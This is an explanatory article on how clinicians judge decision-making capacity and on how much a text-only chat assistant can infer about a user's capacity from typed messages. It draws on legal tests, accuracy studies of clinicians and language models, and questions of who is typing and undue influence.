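# What a text-only conversation cannot reveal about a user's decision-making capacity

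## What decision-making capacity is and how clinicians judge it

Decision-making capacity, or capacity, is a person's ability to make a specific decision at the time it is due. Many writers, especially in the United States, call it "competence". Medicine and the law both depend on it. A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before treatment, and consent is valid only if the person giving it has capacity. Similar conditions apply to making a will, marrying or choosing where to live. In *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity*, Pope (2025) explains to American clinicians that people with capacity may refuse treatment they medically need, even if they may die as a result. When a patient lacks capacity, clinicians first try to restore it. If they cannot, they turn to a substitute, such as a relative or an agent the patient named in advance.

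Doctors can do harm by misjudging capacity in either direction. If they wrongly find that a patient lacks it, they take away that person's right to run their own life, and if they overlook incapacity, they may leave a confused person to live with the results of a choice they were in no state to make.

People now also bring such decisions to chat assistants. A user may ask how to stop taking a medicine or sign over a house, and the assistant usually has only the typed words to judge whether the user is able to decide. Clinicians have much more information when they judge this, so their practice is the obvious standard of comparison, though their judgments can be wrong.

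### The four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso divided capacity into four abilities: understanding information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning with it, and expressing a choice. Their scheme has widely influenced research and practice. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) pairs each ability with questions a doctor can ask a patient.

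Suppose a doctor has prescribed an anticoagulant to a person with an irregular heartbeat. The medicine slows clotting, which lowers the risk of a stroke but makes bleeding more likely. The person bruises easily, is tired of it, and wants to stop taking the medicine.

Understanding means grasping the facts that bear on this choice. The doctor explains the irregular heartbeat, what the tablets do, the risks of taking them and of stopping, and the alternatives, then asks the person to repeat the information in their own words. Someone who thinks the tablets are painkillers has not understood, though a better explanation may correct the mistake.

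Appreciation depends on whether a person believes that the medical facts apply to them. Someone can correctly explain how irregular heartbeats cause strokes and still be convinced that they are not at risk, perhaps because they think a neighbour swapped their test results. Appelbaum suggests asking, "What do you believe will happen if you are not treated?" An answer about patients in general would not show whether the person appreciates their own situation. Delusions and pathological denial are the most common causes of impaired appreciation.

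Reasoning means comparing the options and using the facts and one's own values to reach a choice. A keen carpenter on a blood thinner might say that every small cut now bleeds for an hour, and that staying in the workshop is worth a higher risk of stroke. This counts as reasoning even if the doctor would choose differently, because the doctor is assessing how the person reached the decision, not the decision itself.

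Expressing a choice is usually the easiest requirement to meet. The person has to state a preference, in speech or by other means, and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it. If a person wants to stop treatment in the morning, continue it at midday and stop again by evening, with no new information in between, a psychiatric or neurological condition may be causing the reversals. Appelbaum treats frequent reversals of this kind as a possible sign of incapacity.

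### The test in the Mental Capacity Act

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a similar test in England and Wales. A person lacks capacity in relation to a matter if, at the relevant time, they cannot make the decision for themselves because their mind or brain is impaired or not working as it should. The impairment may be permanent or temporary, so two days of confusion from a fever can count, as can dementia.

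The inability itself can take four forms, which *Mental Capacity Act 2005, Section 3*, in the version current in August 2026, lists as follows:

- being unable to understand the information relevant to the decision;
- being unable to retain it;
- being unable to use or weigh it in making the decision;
- being unable to communicate the decision by any means.

One of these is enough. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* describe the test as "functional" because it looks at the process of deciding.

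For the person taking the anticoagulant, the relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of stopping it, continuing it or putting off the decision. If they can remember the facts about strokes and bleeding long enough to make the choice, forgetting them by the next day does not in itself mean that they lacked capacity. Poor understanding does not count against them if they would follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures. The Act also requires that an impairment cause the inability to decide, so a person who misunderstands the tablets because nobody ever explained them does not lack capacity.

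The drafters of the statutory list deliberately left out the word "appreciation" because they expected it to cause complications, according to Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021) in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, but courts still use the idea. Kane and colleagues collected 131 published judgments from the Court of Protection, the specialist court that hears capacity cases, and from appeals against its decisions. They then sorted the reasons that judges and experts gave for finding capacity present or absent. Appreciation was the most common reason, making up 42% of the reasons that judgments tied to "understand" and 45% of those tied to "use or weigh". One woman in these cases denied that she had schizophrenia and that she needed medication to avoid a relapse and kidney failure. Her case is like the medicine-stopping example, with a failure of appreciation as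 the main problem. In 42% of instances, the judgments did not link the reason to any of the statutory criteria, which suggests that even specialist judges do not apply the test as a checklist.

### What does not show incapacity by itself

The Act presumes that everyone has capacity until somebody establishes that they lack it. If the question reaches a court, the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Anyone who doubts the capacity of the person who wants to stop the anticoagulant must therefore prove that the person lacks it. Before treating a person as unable to decide, others must also have taken all practicable steps to help them do so.

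Capacity is also specific to a decision and a time. Pope describes a patient with fairly severe cognitive problems who can still decide whether to have a drip put in, or name a relative to decide for them, but cannot decide whether to join a clinical trial. In 10 of the 131 court judgments that Kane and colleagues studied, the judge found that the person could make some of the decisions before the court but not others. A person may have capacity to decide to stop an anticoagulant but not to sell a house, and a finding made during a fever is weak evidence of their capacity the following week. A statement such as "she lacks capacity" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decision and the date.

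An unwise choice is weak evidence that a person lacks capacity. The Act forbids treating someone as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise, and Appelbaum likewise holds that patients have the right to make unreasonable choices. His main case is a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who refuses amputation, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Most people might choose otherwise, but she has capacity to refuse if she understands her condition, accepts that she will probably die without the operation, and can weigh that against having it. An odd choice can still be a reason to assess capacity more closely. Tunzi's *Can the Patient Decide?* lists refusal of recommended treatment among the prompts for a careful assessment, along with a sudden change in mental state and consent given too hastily.

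A diagnosis does not establish whether a patient has capacity either, although it affects how likely incapacity is. According to Appelbaum, roughly half of patients in hospital with an acute episode of schizophrenia have an impairment in at least one element of capacity, as do 20 to 25% of those admitted with depression. Many people with mild dementia can decide about treatment, while nobody with severe dementia can. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* (Brown, Tulloch and colleagues, 2013) examined the records of a London mental health service. Among patients whose capacity staff had assessed, 82% of those with organic and developmental disorders lacked it, as did 67% of those with schizophrenia, 53% of those with depression and neurotic disorders, and 29% of those with personality disorders. Staff had usually had some reason to assess these patients, so the figures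 probably overstate how common incapacity is in each group as a whole.

Many clinicians and courts use a sliding scale, in which a person must show the four abilities more convincingly when the likely consequences are more serious. The standard would be higher for stopping an anticoagulant than for stopping a hay fever tablet. Appelbaum defends the scale as sensible policy and notes that some commentators reject it. One awkward result of the scale is that the same person with the same abilities might pass if they agree to keep taking the anticoagulant and fail if they refuse. On either view, the danger of a choice determines how strong the evidence of capacity must be, but it is not evidence that the person lacks the abilities.

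### What a clinician has to go on

Clinicians assess capacity mainly through an interview, but they also use other sources. In the amputation case, the doctor has known the woman for 15 years and has noticed that she has grown more confused over the past year and now seems depressed, which a stranger reading her words would not know. Appelbaum adds that it may help to ask collateral informants, such as relatives or nurses, how the patient is now and used to be. Where possible, Appelbaum says, clinicians should assess a patient at least twice, at different times, before concluding that the patient lacks capacity. Tunzi includes a physical examination and laboratory tests where the case needs them, and Pope's list of things to check includes failing sight or hearing, drug side effects, isolation, and tiredness at certain hours of the day.

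By comparison, a text-only assistant receives only the transcript, meaning all the text the user sends and any notes stored from earlier chats.

| Evidence | What a clinician can draw on | What a text-only chat assistant receives |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Records, and often years of acquaintance | An account at most, and what the user types about themselves |
| Interview | Live answers, with tone, pace and hesitation | Typed answers |
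| History | Notes of diagnoses, medicines and past episodes | Whatever the user mentions, plus any stored notes |
| Informants | Relatives, carers, nurses, other doctors | Normally nobody |
| Observation | Appearance, alertness, movement, conduct on the ward or at home | Nothing outside the text |
| Testing | Cognitive tests, physical examination, blood tests | Replies to questions typed into the chat |
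| Repeated visits | Two or more assessments of the same patient | One session, or several from the same account |

In practice, clinicians do not always get everything in the middle column. In *Experiences of assessing mental capacity in England and Wales*, Ariyo, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) surveyed 611 professionals who assess capacity, about half of them social workers. The difficulties these professionals described included gathering information from other people and finding time for repeat assessments.

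### How often clinicians miss incapacity

Four terms from medical testing also apply to a doctor's judgment of capacity. The base rate is the share of a population that lacks capacity. Sensitivity is the share of people without capacity whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people with capacity whom it doesn't flag. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the person lacks capacity than if the person has it. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help tell whether the person has capacity, a large ratio points towards incapacity, and a ratio near zero points away from it.

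*Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums and Zembrzuska, 2011) reviewed 43 prospective studies of adult medical patients without severe mental illness. Among hospital inpatients, 26% lacked capacity for the treatment decision in question, compared with 2.8% of healthy older people in the comparison groups. Clinicians identified only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity (95% confidence interval 30 to 53%). When they judged that a patient lacked capacity, they were usually right (likelihood ratio 7.9).

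At a base rate of 26%, 260 of every 1,000 inpatients lack capacity and 740 have it. With a sensitivity of 42%, clinicians identify about 109 of the 260 and miss 151. The likelihood ratio of 7.9 is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, so clinicians wrongly flag about 5% of patients who have capacity (0.42 ÷ 7.9), or about 39 of the 740. Specificity is therefore about 95%. Of the 148 patients clinicians flag, 109 (74%) lack capacity. Of the 852 they don't flag, 151 (18%) also lack it.

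A doctor's finding of incapacity raises the probability that a patient lacks capacity from 26% to 74%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 18%. The 74% is a rough estimate, since the confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 2.7 to 13, which would put the probability anywhere between about 49% and 82%. The estimate also applies to hospital wards, and the probability after the same finding would be much lower in a population where incapacity is rare.

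Appelbaum cites a study with an even lower rate of detection. Of 302 medical inpatients with acute conditions, as many as 48% lacked the capacity to consent to treatment, and their care teams had identified only about a quarter of those who lacked it.

Errors of this kind are to be expected given the presumption of capacity. Doctors start by assuming that the patient can decide, and most of the time they assess capacity only implicitly, during ordinary conversation. A polite patient who agrees to the plan gives them little reason to question that assumption. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from assessments that never took place, and the low sensitivity is weak evidence of how well doctors judge capacity when they examine it properly. A chat assistant is in the same position as a doctor in ordinary conversation, because nobody has referred the user to it for an assessment.

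The Mini-Mental State Examination, which scores memory and other mental functions out of 30, helps clinicians judge capacity mainly when the score is high or low. In the review by Sessums and Zembrzuska, a score below 20 had a likelihood ratio of 6.3 for incapacity and a score above 24 had a ratio of 0.14. Scores from 20 to 24 had a ratio of 0.87, which barely changed the likelihood of incapacity. The Aid to Capacity Evaluation, which assesses capacity directly, did better. A positive result had a ratio of 8.5 and a negative result had a ratio of 0.21, so a negative result is much stronger evidence of capacity than a doctor not raising a concern.

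### How far assessors agree

Researchers also ask whether two assessors reach the same verdict on the same patient. They usually report kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance alone and 1 is perfect agreement. Appelbaum describes a study in which five physicians judged patients' competence from videotaped assessments. Their kappa was 0.14, which Appelbaum counts as no better than chance. When researchers gave physicians specific legal standards to apply, kappa rose to 0.46, a large gain from a simple change, though plenty of disagreement remained.

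Assessors agree even more closely when they use structured interviews. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (Okai and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 37 papers and found high agreement between assessors. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) updated that review with 20 newer studies. Ten of them measured agreement, which was again strong. The 2024 review notes that these studies included a semi-structured scale in the assessment, which may have made it more reliable than everyday practice.

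*Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024) tested judgment without such support. Five specialists (a psychiatrist, a forensic psychiatrist, a geriatrician, an anaesthetist and a medico-legal doctor) each conducted unstructured interviews with 34 outpatients who had schizophrenia, and rated them from 0 to 100 on each of four abilities. The ratings differed greatly between specialists. The design probably exaggerates the disagreement a little, because each doctor simulated a scenario from their own field, and a patient may handle a decision about an anaesthetic differently from one about psychiatric drugs. The sample was also small. Still, the result is consistent with the low kappa among the physicians who watched the videotapes.

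High agreement between assessors would not prove them right, since two people using the same tool can make the same mistakes. There is no settled standard for checking their judgments, and different instruments identify different patients as impaired. Marcó-García and colleagues describe one sample of 215 psychiatric inpatients who were assessed in two ways. Only 1.9% were totally incapable by a very low cut-off on the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that scores the four abilities, while 34.9% lacked capacity under Irish legal criteria. Experts also disagree in court. In an earlier study of 40 disputes before the Court of Protection, Kane and colleagues found that professionals disagreed about the person's capacity in 15, and that the judge departed from the experts' shared view in four more.

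In everyday practice, clinicians often assess capacity without the structure that makes good agreement possible. Brown and colleagues searched the records of 17,744 psychiatric admissions between 2006 and 2010 and found a documented capacity assessment in 9.8% of them. Only 14.7% of those assessments explicitly used the Act's criteria, and most gave no criteria or arbitrary ones. Recording may have improved since then. *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity*, a smaller study of 696 admissions at one London centre, reports a recorded assessment in 34.9% of them.

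Training is also uneven. In *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, Cartwright, Indranoi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 American doctors in specialist training. Of these, 58% assessed capacity at least once a week, and 44% had never been trained to do so. The more experienced professionals surveyed by Ariyo and colleagues rated their own competence at 3.94 out of 5 on average, but only nine of the 611 reported using a tool designed for assessing capacity.

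## What a person's words can show about their state of mind

Psychiatrists examine people mostly by talking with them, so a transcript preserves much of their evidence. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) tested how much in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*. An actor trained to play patients gave three unscripted interviews, one each as a person with depression, mania and schizophrenia. Ten language models read the transcripts, while 108 clinicians from three German hospitals, most of them early in their careers, watched the videos. Models and clinicians rated the same 100 symptoms as absent, present or impossible to assess, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of three senior psychiatrists.

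The best model, GPT-5.1, agreed with the senior psychiatrists on 72% of ratings, compared with 68% for the average clinician. The model's biggest lead was in the mania interview, at 76% to 68%. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were also only three interviews, and picking the best of ten models makes the result look better than it is. Still, a model given only text did about as well as clinicians, most of them junior, who could also see and hear the patient.

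Assessing nine of the 100 symptoms, including restlessness, mannerisms and blunted affect (showing little emotion in face or voice), requires watching the patient. GPT-5.1 marked 63% of these ratings as impossible to assess, compared with 3.9% for individual clinicians, and in the schizophrenia interview it got none of the nine right. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) similarly reports that a model's severity scores from interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia were about as reliable as those of human raters, but the researchers suspect that transcripts mainly contain information about whatever the interviewer asked.

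Ordinary conversation can also reveal a lot about a chat user's state of mind, even though there is usually no trained interviewer to draw out their symptoms. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 chats in which one model played a guarded user, with a profile from an American health survey, and another played the assistant. A separate model then tried to work out the profile from the chat. It could recover 33 to 41% of each profile, and its first guesses were right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the chats exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute. A model playing a distressed person may give more hints than a real person would, although the amount of disclosure was similar to that in real counselling transcripts.

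### Disorganised and pressured writing

Psychiatrists use the term "formal thought disorder" for speech in which the ideas do not connect. In a chat, a user might ask about stopping an anticoagulant, then move on to the colour of the tablets and a neighbour's car, with no visible link. Such speech mainly suggests trouble with reasoning, because a person has to keep the options in mind to compare them. In severe cases it also affects the ability to express a choice, because nobody can tell what the person wants.

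Software can detect this kind of disorganisation. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a study by Voppel and colleagues that used connections in meaning within interviews to detect schizophrenia, with 86% sensitivity and 84% specificity. The resulting likelihood ratio of about 5.4 (0.86 ÷ 0.16) applies to the diagnosis, not to incapacity. The same review reports that language models match experts at scoring coherence and tangentiality (drifting away from the point), although the models' scores vary from one run to the next.

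Some useful signals disappear when people type. *Natural language processing and artificial intelligence tools* describes a study by Kim-Dufor and colleagues that sorted interview transcripts into "not at risk", "at risk" and "first psychotic episode" with 82% accuracy. Coherence, the frequency of "I" and filled pauses such as "um" all helped, but few people type "um". Typed messages also lack pauses, which predicted thought disorder on their own in three datasets in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

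Disorganised language also has many causes. According to *Linking spontaneous speech, cognition, and psychopathology across affective and psychotic disorders*, formal thought disorder occurs in up to 81% of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, up to 53% of those with major depression and 6% of healthy people. In *From thought to language*, van der Zande, van Cranenburgh and Tsiwah (2026) compare schizophrenia with Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage that can produce similarly disorganised language. A person with aphasia may know what they want but be unable to put it into words.

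Messages that seem confused can also have more ordinary explanations. *Reading Between the Lines* warns that speech recognition errors can make a coherent speaker look incoherent. A user who dictates messages may therefore seem confused because of the software's errors. People also write disjointedly when they are in a hurry, have trouble with spelling or are using a second language. An autistic user may leave out a step that seems obvious to them, or return to a favourite subject without explaining why.

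Pressured speech is fast, copious and hard to interrupt, and is typical of mania. The nearest equivalent in a chat is a stream of long messages that jump from plan to plan. An assistant that does not receive timestamps can see how much the user writes but not how fast. Pressured writing is relevant to reasoning, because the person may not stop to weigh anything, and sometimes to appreciation, because someone in a manic state may be certain that ordinary risks do not apply to them. But a deadline, good news or a habit of splitting one thought across ten messages can produce much the same pattern.

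The content of a message may be more telling than its style, but an assistant can easily mistake it for an ordinary request. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* that people who lack insight into their condition may discuss a grandiose plan with a chatbot and never mention their health. The assistant would usually need to know more about the person's life to recognise the plan as a symptom.

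### Stated delusions

A delusion that concerns the decision bears most directly on appreciation. If a user wants to stop taking an anticoagulant because they believe the pharmacist has swapped it for poison, there is reason to doubt that they appreciate what the tablets do. An unrelated belief, such as that aliens built the pyramids, has little bearing on that decision.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used a language model to label chat messages that showed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. The model found 80% of the user messages that human raters had marked as delusional, but about a third of the messages it flagged were false alarms. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.53), so some of the model's apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

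A classifier can also be less accurate on a kind of text it wasn't trained on. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier on Reddit posts. It reached a balanced accuracy of 93% on posts it had not seen, and agreed with human ratings on 76% of turns in simulated conversations. The two tests were scored differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

The definition in *The Dynamics of Delusion* excluded jokes, figures of speech and stories, so the model had to judge whether each user was sincere. People who take warfarin, an anticoagulant first sold as rat poison, have an old joke that sounds like a delusion: "My doctor has put me on rat poison." A frightening claim may also be true, since relatives do sometimes tamper with medicines, and the assistant cannot ring the pharmacy to check.

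### Contradictions, lost threads and mistaken facts

Unlike a clinician's memory, a transcript preserves a user's exact words. If a user says they have never had a stroke and later mentions "my stroke last spring", the assistant can compare the two statements. A contradiction about facts bears on the user's ability to understand and retain information, while a contradiction between reasons bears on their reasoning. Repeatedly changing their mind about stopping their tablets bears on their ability to express a choice. However, these inconsistencies may also arise because the user learned something new, left out the word "not" or handed the phone to somebody else.

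Losing the thread of a conversation mainly relates to understanding and retention. A user may ask the same question three times, or answer a question that nobody asked. They may have forgotten the reply, but they may also have returned after a busy afternoon, or found the reply too long or too technical. Repeating a question can also be a sensible way for someone reading in a second language to check the answer.

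Mistakes about the facts of the decision, such as calling the anticoagulant "my painkillers", are the clearest signs of poor understanding because they appear in the text. But a mistake may be a slip or a joke, or the user may never have had a proper explanation. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* recommends checking for language or communication barriers in any capacity assessment. Education, language, mood and tiredness affect scores on cognitive screening tests, according to Psychiatric Times (2025), and they presumably affect what people type too.

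Correct facts are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because a user can copy them from a leaflet or the assistant's last reply. A person can also write fluently while coping badly in daily life.

### Signs of dementia

Dementia can make a person's language vaguer and emptier. This is mainly relevant to understanding and retention, and to reasoning as the illness progresses. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026), language models scored transcripts of people describing a picture. One score was for how much of the important information the speaker mentioned, and a higher score meant worse performance. Claude, one of the models, gave healthy speakers an average of 0.87 and patients 1.70, a gap of 0.83 standard deviations.

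That is a large difference between the groups, but their scores still overlap considerably. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, about one healthy speaker in five would score worse than the average patient. The size of the gap also depended on the model used. It was 0.33 standard deviations with GPT-4o-mini and almost zero with a LLaMA model.

The task made detection easier than it would be in a chat. All the speakers described a picture that the researchers could also see, so the researchers could tell what each speaker had left out. Chat users choose their own subjects, and the assistant rarely knows what a full account would contain. Short or vague messages may come from a user who is tired, dislikes typing or has difficulty writing.

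*Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* describes a test of whether older chatbots could detect Alzheimer's disease. Google's Bard recognised 88.6% of people with the disease but also confidently labelled healthy people as having it, while GPT-4 tended to avoid a clear answer. Even perfect detection of the disease would not show that a person lacks decision-making capacity.

### Emergencies described in full

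Chatbots judge urgency well when a message describes a crisis in detail. Weilnhammer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. A psychiatrist checked the cases. Another model turned each case into a message containing every fact needed to choose the level, and fifteen chatbots then rated the urgency.

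The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies too low (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours, a potentially serious delay. They missed 8.1% of the cases that at least 75% of clinicians had rated as emergencies.

With milder cases, the chatbots were much too cautious. They chose the right level for only 19.6% of cases that needed assessment within a week, which is worse than guessing among four options. They also rated more than half of the routine cases too urgent. Of their 786 errors, 763 overstated the urgency. They generally ranked the cases sensibly by severity, so the main problem was where they drew the lines between levels. Clinicians also agreed with one another less about the middle levels.

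In many of the missed emergencies, the chatbot's explanation described the person as severely deteriorated or no longer able to protect themselves, but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. A person in that condition may well lack capacity, even without suicidal thoughts. The chatbots also reported high confidence in all 23 of these ratings, so their stated confidence did not help identify the errors.

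The typical message was more than 560 words long and left out nothing important, which is a lot to expect from somebody in a crisis. About a quarter of the messages were in the voice of another person, such as a relative, partly because someone with marked confusion is unlikely to start such a chat. For those cases, the study shows what a chatbot can do with a good informant but provides little evidence of how it would interpret the confused person's own messages.

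Performance can be much worse in other settings. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on 60 medical cases written by clinicians. The product underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies. The cases were not primarily psychiatric, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### What messages show and what people feel

Everyday messages are less complete than the triage messages, and their writers are usually not thinking about their health. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can infer from such messages. Eighty adolescents from an American study of depression and suicide risk donated their private Instagram messages, 2,409,023 in total. The adolescents had written just under a third of them, and their contacts had written the rest. The adolescents also completed eight questionnaires about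 the past month.

Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then predicted each adolescent's scores using only messages from the month the questionnaires covered. The researchers tried four ways of supplying the messages. The most successful used a model to suggest how teenagers might mention a question's subject in ordinary conversation, then a search system to retrieve matching passages from the archive.

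The table gives the results for this method. Closeness is 100% when the predicted score equals the reported one, and falls as the gap grows relative to the length of the scale. The correlation shows whether adolescents with higher reported scores also received higher predictions. A value of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means that those with higher reported scores tended to receive lower predictions. Relative spread is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the reported scores, so a value of 0.5 means that the predictions varied half as much as the reported scores.

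| What the questionnaire measured | Closeness | Correlation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad experiences with peers, such as blocking or insults | 91.6% | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Communication about mental health | 82.0% | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Social support | 69.4% | −0.22 | 0.58 |
| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| Sleep disturbance from social media | 73.9% | 0.05 | 0.74 |
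| Tendency to compare oneself with others | 83.3% | −0.14 | 0.45 |
| Sense of belonging | 76.1% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The first three questionnaires are largely about events that can happen in the messages themselves, such as a friend blocking someone, a classmate typing a slur, or the adolescent writing about feeling suicidal. On these, the models could tell the adolescents apart to some extent, though the best correlation, 0.38, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores. The other five depend more on how the adolescents saw their own experience, and the correlations for them were close to zero or negative.

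Comparing oneself with others is the oddest case, because predictions were 83.3% close on average but correlated negatively with people's actual scores. An invented example shows how this can happen. Four people score 2, 3, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model predicts 3.2, 3, 3 and 2.8. The average error is 0.6 points on a scale four points long, so closeness is 85%. But the lowest scorer has the highest prediction and the highest scorer has the lowest, so the correlation is negative. The predictions are close on average because they stay near the middle, where most people are, and have only a fifth of the real spread.

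This kind of accuracy is nearly useless for answering a question about one user. A model that predicts "probably average" for everyone will usually be close, but it will miss the people who differ most from the average, who are the ones an assessor needs to find.

Ding and colleagues also read 204 of the models' written explanations, half for better predictions and half for worse ones. In one, a model cited friends who listened and offered practical help, and predicted a support score of 3.8 for an adolescent who had reported 0. Another model discounted several supportive exchanges and predicted 0 for an adolescent who had reported 3.2. A message can show that a friend offered help, but the adolescent may have found it useless, or may have received many offers because things were going badly.

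The models made a similar mistake when they found no signs of a problem. One found no sign that social media was causing an adolescent anxiety or withdrawal and predicted a score of 0 for problematic use, but the adolescent had reported 3.33. A month of messages without complaints is weak evidence that a person has no problems.

Improving the search for relevant messages did not solve the problem. It raised closeness for seven of the eight questionnaires but lowered it for social support, from 72.7% to 69.4%. Ding and colleagues argue that a better model cannot recover a feeling the messages don't express. The ten models were modest by late 2026 standards and had no access to the content of photos or videos, so newer ones may detect hints that these missed. Those hints would still be indirect evidence of what the adolescent felt.

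The distinction between visible events and inner appraisal also applies to the four abilities. The transcript shows when a user states a choice or explains in their own words what the anticoagulant does. Appreciation is an inner judgment that becomes visible only if the user expresses it, for instance by writing, "I know it prevents strokes, but I'm not the sort of person who has them." If they never mention their own risk, the assistant has no good reason to assume either that they accept it or that they deny it.

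The Instagram results may understate what a chat could reveal, because the adolescents were talking to friends about other things. Someone asking an assistant about a medicine is discussing the decision itself and may well explain what they believe. But the study excluded anyone having a manic or psychotic episode, so it did not test the models on many of the people whose capacity would be most in doubt.

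### Tests of models on capacity itself

The triage study compared urgency ratings with clinical categories, and *Seeing Is Not Knowing* compared predictions with adolescents' answers about their online lives, but neither measured decision-making capacity.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 35 doctors and psychologists. Both groups read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD, rated how well each person functioned, and decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care. In both groups, the ratings were not significantly associated with the decisions about care, so even a sound description of someone's difficulties may not lead to a consistent decision.

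*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent for assessment. A board of three specialists had examined each person and recommended full guardianship, a more limited measure or no guardianship. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet read case summaries and chose among the same outcomes.

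Gemini 3 Pro's answers matched the board's recommendations most often, in 86.3% of cases. The board had recommended full guardianship for 65.8% of the people, so a model that always chose it would have matched the board that often. The models did worst on guardianship under Article 408 of the Turkish Civil Code, which people can request for themselves because of old age, disability or serious illness. They identified only about 30% of these cases and usually chose full guardianship instead, which would have restricted people more than the board thought necessary. The summaries did not include whether the person had requested guardianship, which is legally decisive.

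These summaries contained diagnoses, examiners' findings and scores for daily functioning, but not the person's account in their own words. One example given to the models described a woman as disoriented, with trouble following the interview and impaired insight. Specialists had already done work that a chat assistant would have to do from typed messages. Guardianship also covers a person's affairs in general rather than a single decision. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published tests of whether a model can judge capacity for a specific decision from a person's own typed words.

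## Who is typing: identity, age and other people's influence

Typed words are evidence of a person's capacity only if that person wrote them. On a hospital ward, staff rarely doubt who is answering their questions, because they check the patient's name and date of birth and can see who is speaking. They can then connect the answers to a medical record, an age and what the patient said last week. If a woman can explain her anticoagulant on Monday but not on Thursday, the doctor knows that the same person has changed and can look for a cause, such as an infection or a new drug.

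A chat service can usually identify only the account in use. Pragya Misra, an OpenAI executive in India, said the company's teen protections follow the account, not the device, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*. A parent and a teenager with separate accounts on one computer can therefore each get the right version. If they share an account, the service has to treat them as one person.

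### When the words are not the user's own

Suppose a married couple share an account. The husband asks how to stop his anticoagulant, and two days later his wife asks how to make sure he keeps taking it. If neither says who is writing, the messages may look like one person repeatedly changing their mind, which can be a sign of incapacity. Stored notes may also attribute his heart condition and her memory clinic appointment to the same person. The assistant therefore can't treat inconsistency as evidence of impairment, or judge change by comparing new messages with the account's history, because two people wrote that history.

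A carer may type for someone whose hands shake or whose sight is poor. This can be the kind of help that the Mental Capacity Act requires, and a choice passed on by a carer can still be the person's own. But the assistant can then infer little about that person's understanding or reasoning from the quality of the writing. A daughter may turn her father's muddled answer into a clear one, or shorten his careful reasons to "he wants to stop". A doctor in the room would hear them both. If the daughter writes "I'm typing for my dad", the assistant can at least treat the message as an informant's report.

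The replies may also come from another AI system. A user might paste the assistant's questions into a different chatbot, or ask a writing tool to tidy up a rough draft. A well-organised message is then poor evidence of organised thinking, and a correct explanation is poor evidence of understanding. The choice may still be the user's, as when someone with aphasia uses a writing tool to express a decision they have already made. Without seeing the draft, the assistant can't tell whether the tool corrected the spelling or supplied the reasons.

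When a relative dictates, the words a user types may not express the user's own view. An elderly woman might write that her house is too big for her, that her son has been very good to her and that she wants to sign the house over to him. Her son may have dictated this, in which case it is not evidence of how she weighed the decision. She may also have chosen the words herself because she is afraid of him.

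### Pressure from another person

Undue influence is pressure or persuasion so strong that a decision is no longer really the person's own. It is different from incapacity. A woman who is afraid of her son may understand what signing over the house means, accept that she could lose her home, compare the options and state a choice clearly. She could answer every question about the four abilities well and still not be free to decide for herself.

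English courts distinguish a lack of capacity from another person's influence. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman injured in a car accident refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that her refusal did not bind the doctors. Lord Donaldson, one of the judges, thought that her medical condition had left her unable to make a binding decision, and that her mother's influence would have invalidated the refusal even if she had been able to make one.

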